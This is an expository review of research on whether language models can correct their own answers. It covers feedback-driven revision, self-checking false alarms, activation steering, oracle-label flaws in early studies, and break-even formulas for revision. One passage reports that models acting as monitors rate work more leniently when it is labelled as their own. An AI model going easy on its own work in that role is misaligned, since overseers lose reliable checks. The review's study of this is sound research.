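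In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated models' ability to repair their answers by giving them exact feedback. They gave 19 models three kinds of writing task, with 480 tasks of each kind, whose rules a program could check exactly. The first kind required a set number of words and the preservation of certain phrases. The second required particular words in particular positions. The third required a set number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete. The model had eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once.

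| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

Model size explains little of this, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than a model four times as large. Better first drafts don't explain it either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded on 84.6% of them and Qwen on 15.8%.

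Jiang and colleagues also held a draft fixed and varied only the requested change in length. Each model made characteristic errors that recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B could delete too much when told to cut and add too little when told to lengthen. For another Qwen model, the median change in length was zero for every request from ten words fewer to twenty words more.

Between 79% and 90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task, included a draft identical to an earlier one. The model may be copying its previous drafts, which it can see in the conversation. In a follow-up on length tasks, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation after Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B had repeated a draft, but kept the current draft and feedback. This raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to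 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common.

The strongest models now almost always act on exact feedback in tasks like these. Failure to do so remains a serious problem for the small open models that many people run on their own computers. Self-critique rarely produces feedback this exact. "Delete seven words" specifies the repair almost completely, whereas "the second argument is weak" leaves the reviser to work out nearly all of it. Near-perfect scores on these tasks therefore do not imply near-perfect repair of an argument or a proof.

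### Leniency and invented faults

Models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other wrong answers, for at least two possible reasons. A model may judge the same text more gently if it appears to be the model's own. The content may also matter, because a model's own mistakes are ones that it finds plausible.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate the two. A model rates a piece of work, such as a change to a program, from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. The work is either unlabeled or presented as something the model wrote in the same response or in an earlier turn. In the control condition, only the label changes, so any difference in rating must come from the label. The subtitle, "When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves", indicates that models rate work more leniently when it is presented as their own. Tsui's results with planted errors are consistent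 with this, because models left the errors uncorrected when they appeared in the models' own turn, even though the models had not written them.

Models also make the opposite mistake of finding fault with a right answer. Samanta and colleagues had each of their eight models check its own answers with no outside help. A single check flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers but also about a third of the right ones. The researchers then ran nine checks on each answer and tried different rules for combining the results.

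| Rule for flagging an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Any of nine objects | 94.6% | 30.9% |
| Most of nine object | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| All nine object | 34.7% | 94.6% |

Stricter rules mostly caught more mistakes but also flagged more correct answers, and looser rules did the reverse. A majority vote did slightly better than a single check on both counts. A lenient model and a harsh one can therefore be equally poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and asking a model to be harsher will not necessarily make it more accurate. Some models may also be too harsh or too lenient by default. On the programming runs that Rahman and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs and about 55% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%. The figures for correct runs are calculated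 from each model's published precision.

Thorough checking adds to the problem. Tyen and colleagues compared one verdict on a whole solution, a yes or no for each step, and written reasoning about each step. As the checking became more elaborate, the models did considerably worse on solutions that contained no mistake. The researchers suggest a simple reason, which is that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly objects with probability *p*, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

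$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model checks a correct ten-step solution one step at a time, with a 5% false alarm rate per step, it has a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one step, assuming the checks are independent. Real checks on one solution are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still tend to rise with the number of steps.

These experiments did not compare a neutral request with one that presupposed a fault, so it is less clear how much the request itself contributes. The best evidence is the earlier result that GPT-5.2-Codex became more doubtful of both working and broken changes when told to hunt for bugs. Samanta and colleagues found that a model sometimes declared its answer wrong but could not name a faulty step when asked. This was a useful warning sign because in many of these cases the answer had been right, so their system went back to the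 original answer whenever it happened.

### Signals inside the model

A model may also detect an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four open reasoning models. They inserted an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the model's working, let the model continue, and compared the conclusion it reached in the working with the final answer it then gave.

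Three of the models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On school problems, between 55% and 78% of their attempts reached a wrong conclusion in the working but gave the right final answer. In one case the working ended at $20, but the model gave the user the correct answer, $18. These models openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected its error in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer without mentioning the error in 20.1%.

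Silent recovery persisted on new problems, so it wasn't limited to well-known ones whose answers the models might have memorised. The models might also have ignored the working and solved the problem afresh. To make that harder, the researchers hid the question in one test and made the final answer begin "Based on my thinking above" in another. Silent recovery persisted in both.

The next step was to look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Phan and colleagues took 1,000 questions and averaged the activations during the final answer, once for runs with a planted error and silent recovery and once for normal runs. They subtracted one average from the other to get what they call the critique vector, *v*. They could then add a multiple of it to the activations *h* while the model was working:

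$$v=\bar h_{\text{planted error}}-\bar h_{\text{normal}},\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha v$$

"Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly" were among the words the vector made more likely by the largest amount. Adding the vector (α = 1) raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On a separate test of finding faulty steps, adding it improved models' detection by about five percentage points. Changing the activations changed the behaviour, which is much better evidence than a correlation. But adding the vector sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct steps, so it may partly control how readily a model objects.

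Tsui ran a related experiment on the difference between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's turn. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised its success on school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" also helped a great deal but hardly moved the activations in that direction, so there is apparently more than one way to trigger a correction.

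Neither experiment shows that models detect most of their ordinary mistakes without reporting them. A model probably wouldn't have made the planted mistake itself, so it already has the knowledge needed to reject it, and the mistake may stand out simply because it is unlikely text. When Phan and colleagues didn't alter the working, silent recovery nearly vanished. Their figures imply that when the working went wrong naturally, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases.

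The gains from adding the critique vector on ordinary problems were correspondingly modest, and accuracy fell slightly in a couple of cases. Phan and colleagues suspect that errors on difficult competition problems come from missing knowledge, which a model cannot gain by becoming more critical of its answers.

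## Why did early studies of self-revision disagree?

In March 2023, three papers reported large gains from having language models criticise and revise their own answers. That October, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that revision usually made answers to reasoning questions worse. The dispute that followed through 2023 and 2024 was mainly about method. The studies differed in what they told the model, how they worded their requests and what they compared the revised answers with. Their results on mathematics agree quite well once those differences are taken into account.

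These studies mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so tests from 2026 are a better guide to current models. But the early studies' mistakes in method are still easy to make.

### The Self-Refine loop

The best known of the three methods uses a single model *M* for every step and needs no extra training. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set it out as a loop. Given a task *x*:

1. Write a first answer, $y_0=M(p_{\text{gen}},x)$.
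2. Write feedback on the current answer, $f_t=M(p_{\text{fb}},x,y_t)$.
3. Stop and return $y_t$ if the feedback calls for no further changes, or if the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments).
4. Otherwise write a revision, $y_{t+1}=M(p_{\text{refine}},x,y_0,f_0,\dots,y_t,f_t)$, and go back to step 2.

Each *p* is a prompt with worked examples. The revision prompt also contains every earlier draft and its feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The example feedback is specific about what to change and how. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The feedback was that the loop was slow and should be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the revision used.

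The researchers tried the loop on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Replying in a conversation | Comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Making a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Making a program readable | Variables well named | 27.4% | 56.2% |
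| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Inventing an acronym | Comparisons won | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |

The gain averaged about 20 percentage points across tasks and models. Some tasks had no automatic measure, so the researchers compared pairs of outputs themselves, without knowing which was which, and also used GPT-4 as a judge. The content of the feedback mattered a lot on some tasks. In reversing sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. The scores for making programs faster were much closer, at 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%.

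Mathematics was the clear exception. GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained 0.2 points each. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to notice errors, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When the loop revised only wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 a little under 1.

The most optimistic of the early papers also examined 35 cases from mathematics and program optimization where the loop had failed. In 61% of them the feedback suggested an unsuitable fix, in 33% it put the error in the wrong place, and in only 6% the model carried out good feedback badly. So even this paper found that the critique was the weak point, and that the loop did almost nothing on mathematics.

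### Stopping at the right answer

The other two papers did report large gains on reasoning questions. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, told GPT-3.5 to "find problems" with its answer and then improve it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 78.0% to 85.4%. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model write a short reflection after each failed attempt and keep it in memory for the next one. On 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% when the prompt included the relevant text.

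Both gains depended on oracle labels, meaning the known correct answers. Kim and colleagues stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the label, and Shinn and colleagues retried only the questions that the model had got wrong. Neither procedure could therefore spoil a right answer. To see how much this matters, let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and *h* the harm rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong):

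$$\text{accuracy without labels}=a(1-h)+(1-a)\,r$$

$$\text{accuracy with labels}=a+(1-a)\,r$$

The second expression can't fall below *a*, however poor the model's judgement is. This was the first of three criticisms Huang and colleagues made of the earlier work. They ran the same kind of loop with labels, then without them, letting the model decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle labels | Two rounds without labels |
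|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain turned into a loss. Some of the losses were small, and the HotpotQA results came from only 100 questions, but GPT-4 solved 13 fewer of its 200 GSM8K problems.

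Accuracy can rise a lot without useful critiques if labels reveal which answers are wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked at random among the remaining options whenever an answer was marked wrong would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two rounds. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its critiques.

Two GSM8K problems show GPT-3.5's revision working and failing. In the first, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absences twice and answered $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it noticed the mistake and corrected the total to $24. In the second, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts cost $5 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when asked to find problems,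 it reported a mistake that wasn't there and ended with a wrong answer. Across GSM8K, it kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

The researchers largely agreed on the facts. Kim and colleagues had themselves reported that without labels their loop matched ordinary prompting on half of their reasoning tests and did worse on the rest. Part of Huang and colleagues' complaint was that some papers put such details where few readers would see them.

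Results with labels are still some evidence about how well a model repairs its errors, though not about whether it detects them. When Shinn and colleagues let the model retry its failed HotpotQA questions without reflections, it solved none of them, so the reflections helped.

Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments are fairer, since the model wrote and ran its own tests and had no access to the official ones. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% on the first attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%. Shinn and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits. Each result differs from the first attempt by only four problems, but both are consistent with Huang and colleagues' results.

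### Unequal computation

Huang and colleagues' second criticism was that earlier studies had not compared revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation. One round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five, so a revised answer may beat a single first answer simply because the model had more chances.

Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate with self-consistency. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Self-consistency samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues ran both on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with an early version of GPT-3.5, which solved 76.7% of them with a single answer.

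| Answers written per problem | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The original debate study compared debate with self-consistency over three answers, and debate does slightly better than that baseline. When both methods use nine answers, debate scores five points lower. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works mainly as a kind of vote among several attempts, and that counting votes works better than debate.

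This is strong evidence about debate, but it applies less directly to a model criticising a single answer. Self-consistency also works most easily when answers can match exactly, as numbers do, and there is no obvious way to take the most common of nine conversational replies. For writing tasks, Madaan and colleagues had compared each Self-Refine output with four first answers from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the revised output to all four. Saunders and colleagues' critique-based revisions of summaries, by contrast, had done only about as well as the best of several new answers.

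### A weak first prompt

The comparison with four first answers doesn't address the third objection, that the first prompt may leave out part of the task. If the missing part appears only in the feedback prompt, the revision will be better even if the model can't find its own mistakes.

In the Self-Refine task of writing text with 20 to 30 required concepts, the original first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after seven calls to the model. They then added an instruction to the first prompt to include *all* the concepts, and coverage reached 81.8% after a single call. Revising those answers with the same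 procedure lowered it to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues later found a more striking case in the Self-Refine prompts for conversation. The prompt for the first reply listed "not interesting" and not very engaging among the desired qualities of a response. The feedback prompt then marked replies down for being dull. GPT-4 made its largest gain on conversation, from 25.4% to 74.6%. Nobody in these studies reran the experiment with a sensible first prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would have remained, but the published figure is not good evidence that GPT-4 could improve its best reply.

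This criticism is weaker when users can't say in advance what they want, or when a long list of requirements makes the first attempt harder. A model, like a human writer, may find it easier to draft first and check the requirements afterwards. But testing whether that procedure helps requires a first prompt that also lists the requirements.

### Replies to Huang and colleagues

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied most directly to Huang and colleagues in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They argued that Huang and colleagues had also tested revision unfairly, by asking models to "find problems" and running some at a non-zero temperature.

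Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Suppose that a model is deciding whether its answer is right, and that it gives "yes" a probability of *α* at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T}+(1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

If *α*, the probability that the model accepts its answer at temperature 1, is 0.7, the model rejects that answer 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% at temperature 0.5 and never at zero. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rejections at higher temperatures as random errors. Since most first answers are right, random changes spoil more answers than they fix.

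The argument is sound, but temperature explains little of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature 0, and both lost accuracy when they revised their answers. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 gained 0.1 points from self-revision at temperature 0 and lost 1.9 at temperature 1. With the "find problems" wording, it lost 7.6 points even at temperature 0.

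The wording of the request mattered much more. Liu and colleagues compared three requests and counted how many of GPT-3.5's answers to the 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions changed. The model had first answered 75.9% of the questions correctly.

| Request | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems with the answer | 32 | 149 | 66.3% |
| Decide whether the answer is correct | 16 | 57 | 72.6% |
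| Verify whether it is the most appropriate answer | 12 | 11 | 76.0% |

The neutral request cut the harm rate from 16.1% to 1.2%, which supports the complaint about wording. But it also cut the recovery rate from 10.9% to 4.1%. It mostly stopped GPT-3.5 from changing its answers, and the net gain from checking was one more right answer out of 1,221.

The other models gave similar results. With the neutral request at temperature zero, average accuracy over the tests rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues found these average gains statistically significant, so revision doesn't always lower accuracy. But the gains are very small for a procedure that takes three calls, and the study didn't compare them with the gains from self-consistency.

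A few of the gains were much larger, but they look suspicious. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the 3-billion-parameter version got 85.2% with its first answers. A larger model in the same family should not normally do that much worse on school mathematics, so something other than reasoning, perhaps the format of its answers, may have held down the larger model's first score.

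Liu and colleagues suggest that revision might work the way chain-of-thought prompting does, by giving the model more useful text to base its final answer on. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In one test, GPT-3.5 first answered without being asked for reasoning, and a revision that began with reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 75.9%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.9%, with no revision. These results fit Liu and colleagues' explanation, but they support Huang and colleagues' case at least as much, since a better first prompt worked as well as revising.

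Huang and colleagues had already tested part of this objection by trying other wordings. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds. The neutral request therefore removed most of the harm for GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, but not for Llama 2.

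In another reply, Liu and colleagues cite a method by Li and colleagues in which the model revises its answer according to how confident it is in that answer. The method raised accuracy in four models, but Liu and colleagues caution that models are often confident when they are wrong.

Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning, so their title is narrower than the common summary that language models can't correct themselves. They accepted that revision might improve style or safety, because a model can often recognize an inappropriate reply even when it can't find an error in a calculation.

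### Three questions under one name

Kamoi and colleagues' survey argues that many of these papers had not said exactly which question they were asking. It separates three questions, each of which needs a different experiment:

| Question | Required first answer | Required comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its answer unaided? | The best it can give with the same information | The first answer |
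| Can it do so with outside information or extra training? | The best it can give with those same resources | The first answer |
| Is the final result better than other methods give? | Any | Strong alternatives at similar cost |

The second row rules out some experiments that seem reasonable. Suppose a model answers from memory and then uses a search engine to correct itself. The final answer may be excellent, but the model could have searched before answering, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting an answer works better than searching first. Running a program to find its bugs is different, because the model has to write the program before anyone can run it. Kamoi and colleagues consider that comparison fair.

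They call a method unrealistic if it depends on oracle labels, since a user who had the correct answer wouldn't need the model. That rules out the reasoning results of Kim and colleagues and the HotpotQA results of Shinn and colleagues as evidence on any of the three questions. Self-Refine is realistic, but its weak initial prompts make it unsuitable as evidence on the first question.

After this sorting, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study that showed a prompted model improving its own best answers without outside help, except on the unusually easy-to-check tasks mentioned earlier. They found wide agreement that revision works with reliable external feedback, and that training on large sets of feedback also helps.

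The survey qualifies Huang and colleagues' conclusion by pointing out that most studies of unaided revision, including theirs, used simple feedback prompts, so better prompts might work better. Failure with one crude request is therefore weak evidence that a model can't correct itself. Improvement over an answer to a crude first prompt is also weak evidence of that ability.

### What a fair test requires

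Most of the following conditions come from recommendations by Huang and colleagues and by Kamoi and colleagues. The last two follow from the problems in the results above.

- **Keep the correct answers out of the loop.** The model, or a rule that a real user could apply, must decide when to stop. The test must also include questions that the model got right at first, since those are the ones that revision can spoil.
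- **Put the whole task in the first prompt.** Any requirement that appears in the feedback prompt should appear there too, and the experimenters should put as much effort into the first prompt as into the later ones.
- **Give both steps the same resources where possible.** If a search engine or extra training could improve the first answer, the model should have it from the start.
- **Compare methods at equal cost.** Revision should compete with self-consistency, or with choosing the best of several new answers, using about the same amount of computation.
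- **Assess the critiques directly.** Someone should check whether they found real errors, not only whether the final answer improved.
- **Try several neutral requests before reporting a failure.** The results for "find problems" show how much the wording of a single request can cost.
- **Count fixed and spoiled answers separately, and test enough questions.** If revision fixes *f* answers and spoils *s* out of *n*, accuracy changes by (*f* − *s*)/*n*, with a standard error of roughly √(*f* + *s*)/*n* when the two are close. For GPT-3.5 with Liu and colleagues' neutral request, that is a gain of 0.08 points with a standard error of about 0.4, which is indistinguishable from no change.

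## When does revising an answer help, and when does it harm?

When a model revises its answers, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number made wrong, so the score may hardly move even when dozens of answers have changed in each direction.

Subtracting the first accuracy, *a*, from the earlier formula for accuracy without labels gives the change, where *r* is again the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate:

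$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

The first term is the share of all answers that revision fixes, and the second is the share that it spoils. They are equal when *a* has the break-even value

$$a^*=\frac{r}{r+h}$$

Revision raises a model's accuracy if the accuracy of its first answers is below a break-even level, *a*\*, and lowers it if that accuracy is above *a*\*. For example, if revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right answers wrong, *a*\* is 75%.

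Revision therefore becomes riskier as first answers improve. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that for revision to break even, the recovery rate must be three times the harm rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake. This makes it less surprising that GPT-4, in Huang and colleagues' early test, solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems at first but had only 183 right after one round of revision. Since only nine of its first answers were wrong, Reitich calculates that it spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. A harm rate between 4% and 9% was enough to lower its accuracy.

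### The same recovery rate with opposite results

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the four outcomes for 29 open models. Two of the results show how much starting accuracy matters. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
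| Wrong, became right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| First accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even accuracy | 64.6% | 86.5% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers, and the larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. But the smaller model started with 1,089 wrong answers and 230 right ones, while the larger model started with 349 wrong and 2,921 right. The larger model's initial accuracy was slightly above its break-even value, the accuracy at which revision fixes as many answers as it spoils, so revision lowered its accuracy. If it had spoiled right answers at the smaller model's rate, its accuracy would have fallen by about 13 percentage points.

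The first score of 17.4% is suspiciously low. In Tsui's experiments, the same Llama model solved 65% of a set of school problems even when the user's message contained a mistake. Other capable models also started very low on GSM8K in Zhang's study, including Gemma 3 27B at 21%. These scores are probably low because the prompts left ordinary models little room to write out their working. The gain of 25.5 points is real and illustrates the formula well, but it is weak evidence that revision would improve a well-prompted first answer.

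### Results across 29 models

In Zhang's third test, Corr2Cause, a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Not every model took every test. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test that were run.

| Test | Combinations | Accuracy fell | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 1.7 points | 60.9 points |
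| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 25.5 points | 12.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 27.6 points | 41.2 points |

The formula helps explain why results were worst on BoolQ. First answers there were 86% accurate on average, so a model needed a recovery rate about six times its harm rate to break even. Of the 20 losses, 12 were smaller than one point.

Some of the extreme results probably have little to do with how well the models judged their answers. Devstral 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, where random guessing on the yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. Zhang's software marked answers wrong when it couldn't read them, which may account for much of the fall. The large gains on Corr2Cause are also suspect. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored exactly 84.77% before and after revision, and Qwen3 4B had the same score before revision. The three models were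 probably giving the more common answer to every question, since matching scores would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Qwen3 Coder 30B made the largest gain, from 56.1% to 83.7%, but it may only have started giving the more common answer more often.

Zhang had complete records of individual answers for only two models on GSM8K. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, had 533 right answers both before and after revision. This stable score can mislead, because the software as well as the model kept first answers in place. The prompt told the model to say whether it was keeping or changing its answer. It explicitly kept 869 answers, and the software treated another 432 replies as decisions to keep.

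Zhang also warns that the models ran with different settings and length limits, and that the study left out commercial frontier models and harder modern tests. The counts are good evidence that open models often spoil answers when they revise them, but they don't reliably show how much a particular current model would gain or lose by revising.

### The wording of the request

To isolate the effect of wording, Zhang gave 11 models five requests to revise the same first answers on BoolQ. In the neutral version, Zhang asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, one more forcefully than the other, and two pressed it to switch.

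All five requests lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Pressing models to switch fixed more answers but spoiled even more. At BoolQ's average starting accuracy, a request that raises the recovery rate by five percentage points helps only if it raises the harm rate by less than about 0.8 points. Oddly, asking models to keep their answers lowered accuracy more than the neutral request did, even though a model that keeps every answer loses no accuracy. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so the differences between the milder requests may be noise.

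Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 had shown the same trade-off: the neutral wording prevented most of the harmful changes but also most of the corrections. Developers can adjust how readily a model changes its answers by rewording the request, but neither study found a wording that made models much better at choosing which answers to change.

Adding text to a revision request can make a model break more of its correct answers. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the request also included supporting material written by Mistral, another model, it broke 100 (28.0%). The experiment covered only working programs, so the material might have helped with faulty ones. A bad critique, which also adds text to the request, could plausibly have a similar effect.

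### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

The most favourable recent results come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, in which Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues chose tasks where they thought revision might work. They tested five models on six benchmarks. Three were word games. The others were a set of 234 logic formulas, whose solutions are easy to check; BBEH, a collection of 23 kinds of difficult puzzle; and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after revision, with BBEH split by answer format.

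| Model | Logic formulas | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
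| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

("Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the first three tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

The gains on logic formulas were large for every model with room to improve, while gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. Scores rose in 31 of 35 comparisons, including those on word games, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. One of the four falls was Claude Haiku 4.5's score in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. The model replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns.

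The published outcomes also allow a calculation of the recovery and harm rates, which are more revealing than the gains. These are the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Test | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | First accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 74% | 0% | 100% | 75.6% |
| BBEH, short answer | 14% | 24% | 37% | 28.8% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 34% | 35.0% |
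| HLE, multiple choice | 12% | 77% | 14% | 11.0% |

On logic formulas, the model fixed most of its errors and made no right answers wrong, as real checking should. On HLE, it made 17 of its 22 right answers wrong and fixed 22 of its 178 wrong ones, for a net gain of five. The other models, except Gemini Pro, also made more than half of their right answers wrong on HLE. Guessing among five options would score 20%, so a model that starts well below that can gain by replacing its answers with almost anything else. I would not count those gains as evidence of self-correction.

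To find out what made revision work, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to check answers to each of the 23 kinds of BBEH puzzle. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain from revision was 0.65, where 1 means the two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Ratings of how much reasoning a puzzle required also correlated with the gain, at 0.54.

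Revision tends to help more when answers are easier to check, but the relationship is fairly loose. Counting objects and sorting words are easy to check, and revision raised accuracy on them by 10.1 and 7.9 points. Film recommendations are hard to check, and revision lowered accuracy on them by 4.3 points. But the task rated easiest to check, finding the first mistake in a worked solution about closing brackets, gained only 3.1 points. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which were rated about average for ease of checking. For individual models, the correlation between ease of checking and gain in accuracy ranged from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

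Two features of the study make its gains hard to compare with other methods. First, the researchers told the model to check the clauses of logic formulas one by one only when they asked for a revision. They kept new facts and requirements out of the revision requests, but they could have included this instruction in the first request too. Second, they ran every model at temperature 0 and left sampling-based methods for later work. The study therefore doesn't compare revision with self-consistency, or with making a second attempt from scratch and keeping whichever solution satisfies the formula. Its results show that revision can improve answers to easily checked problems, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

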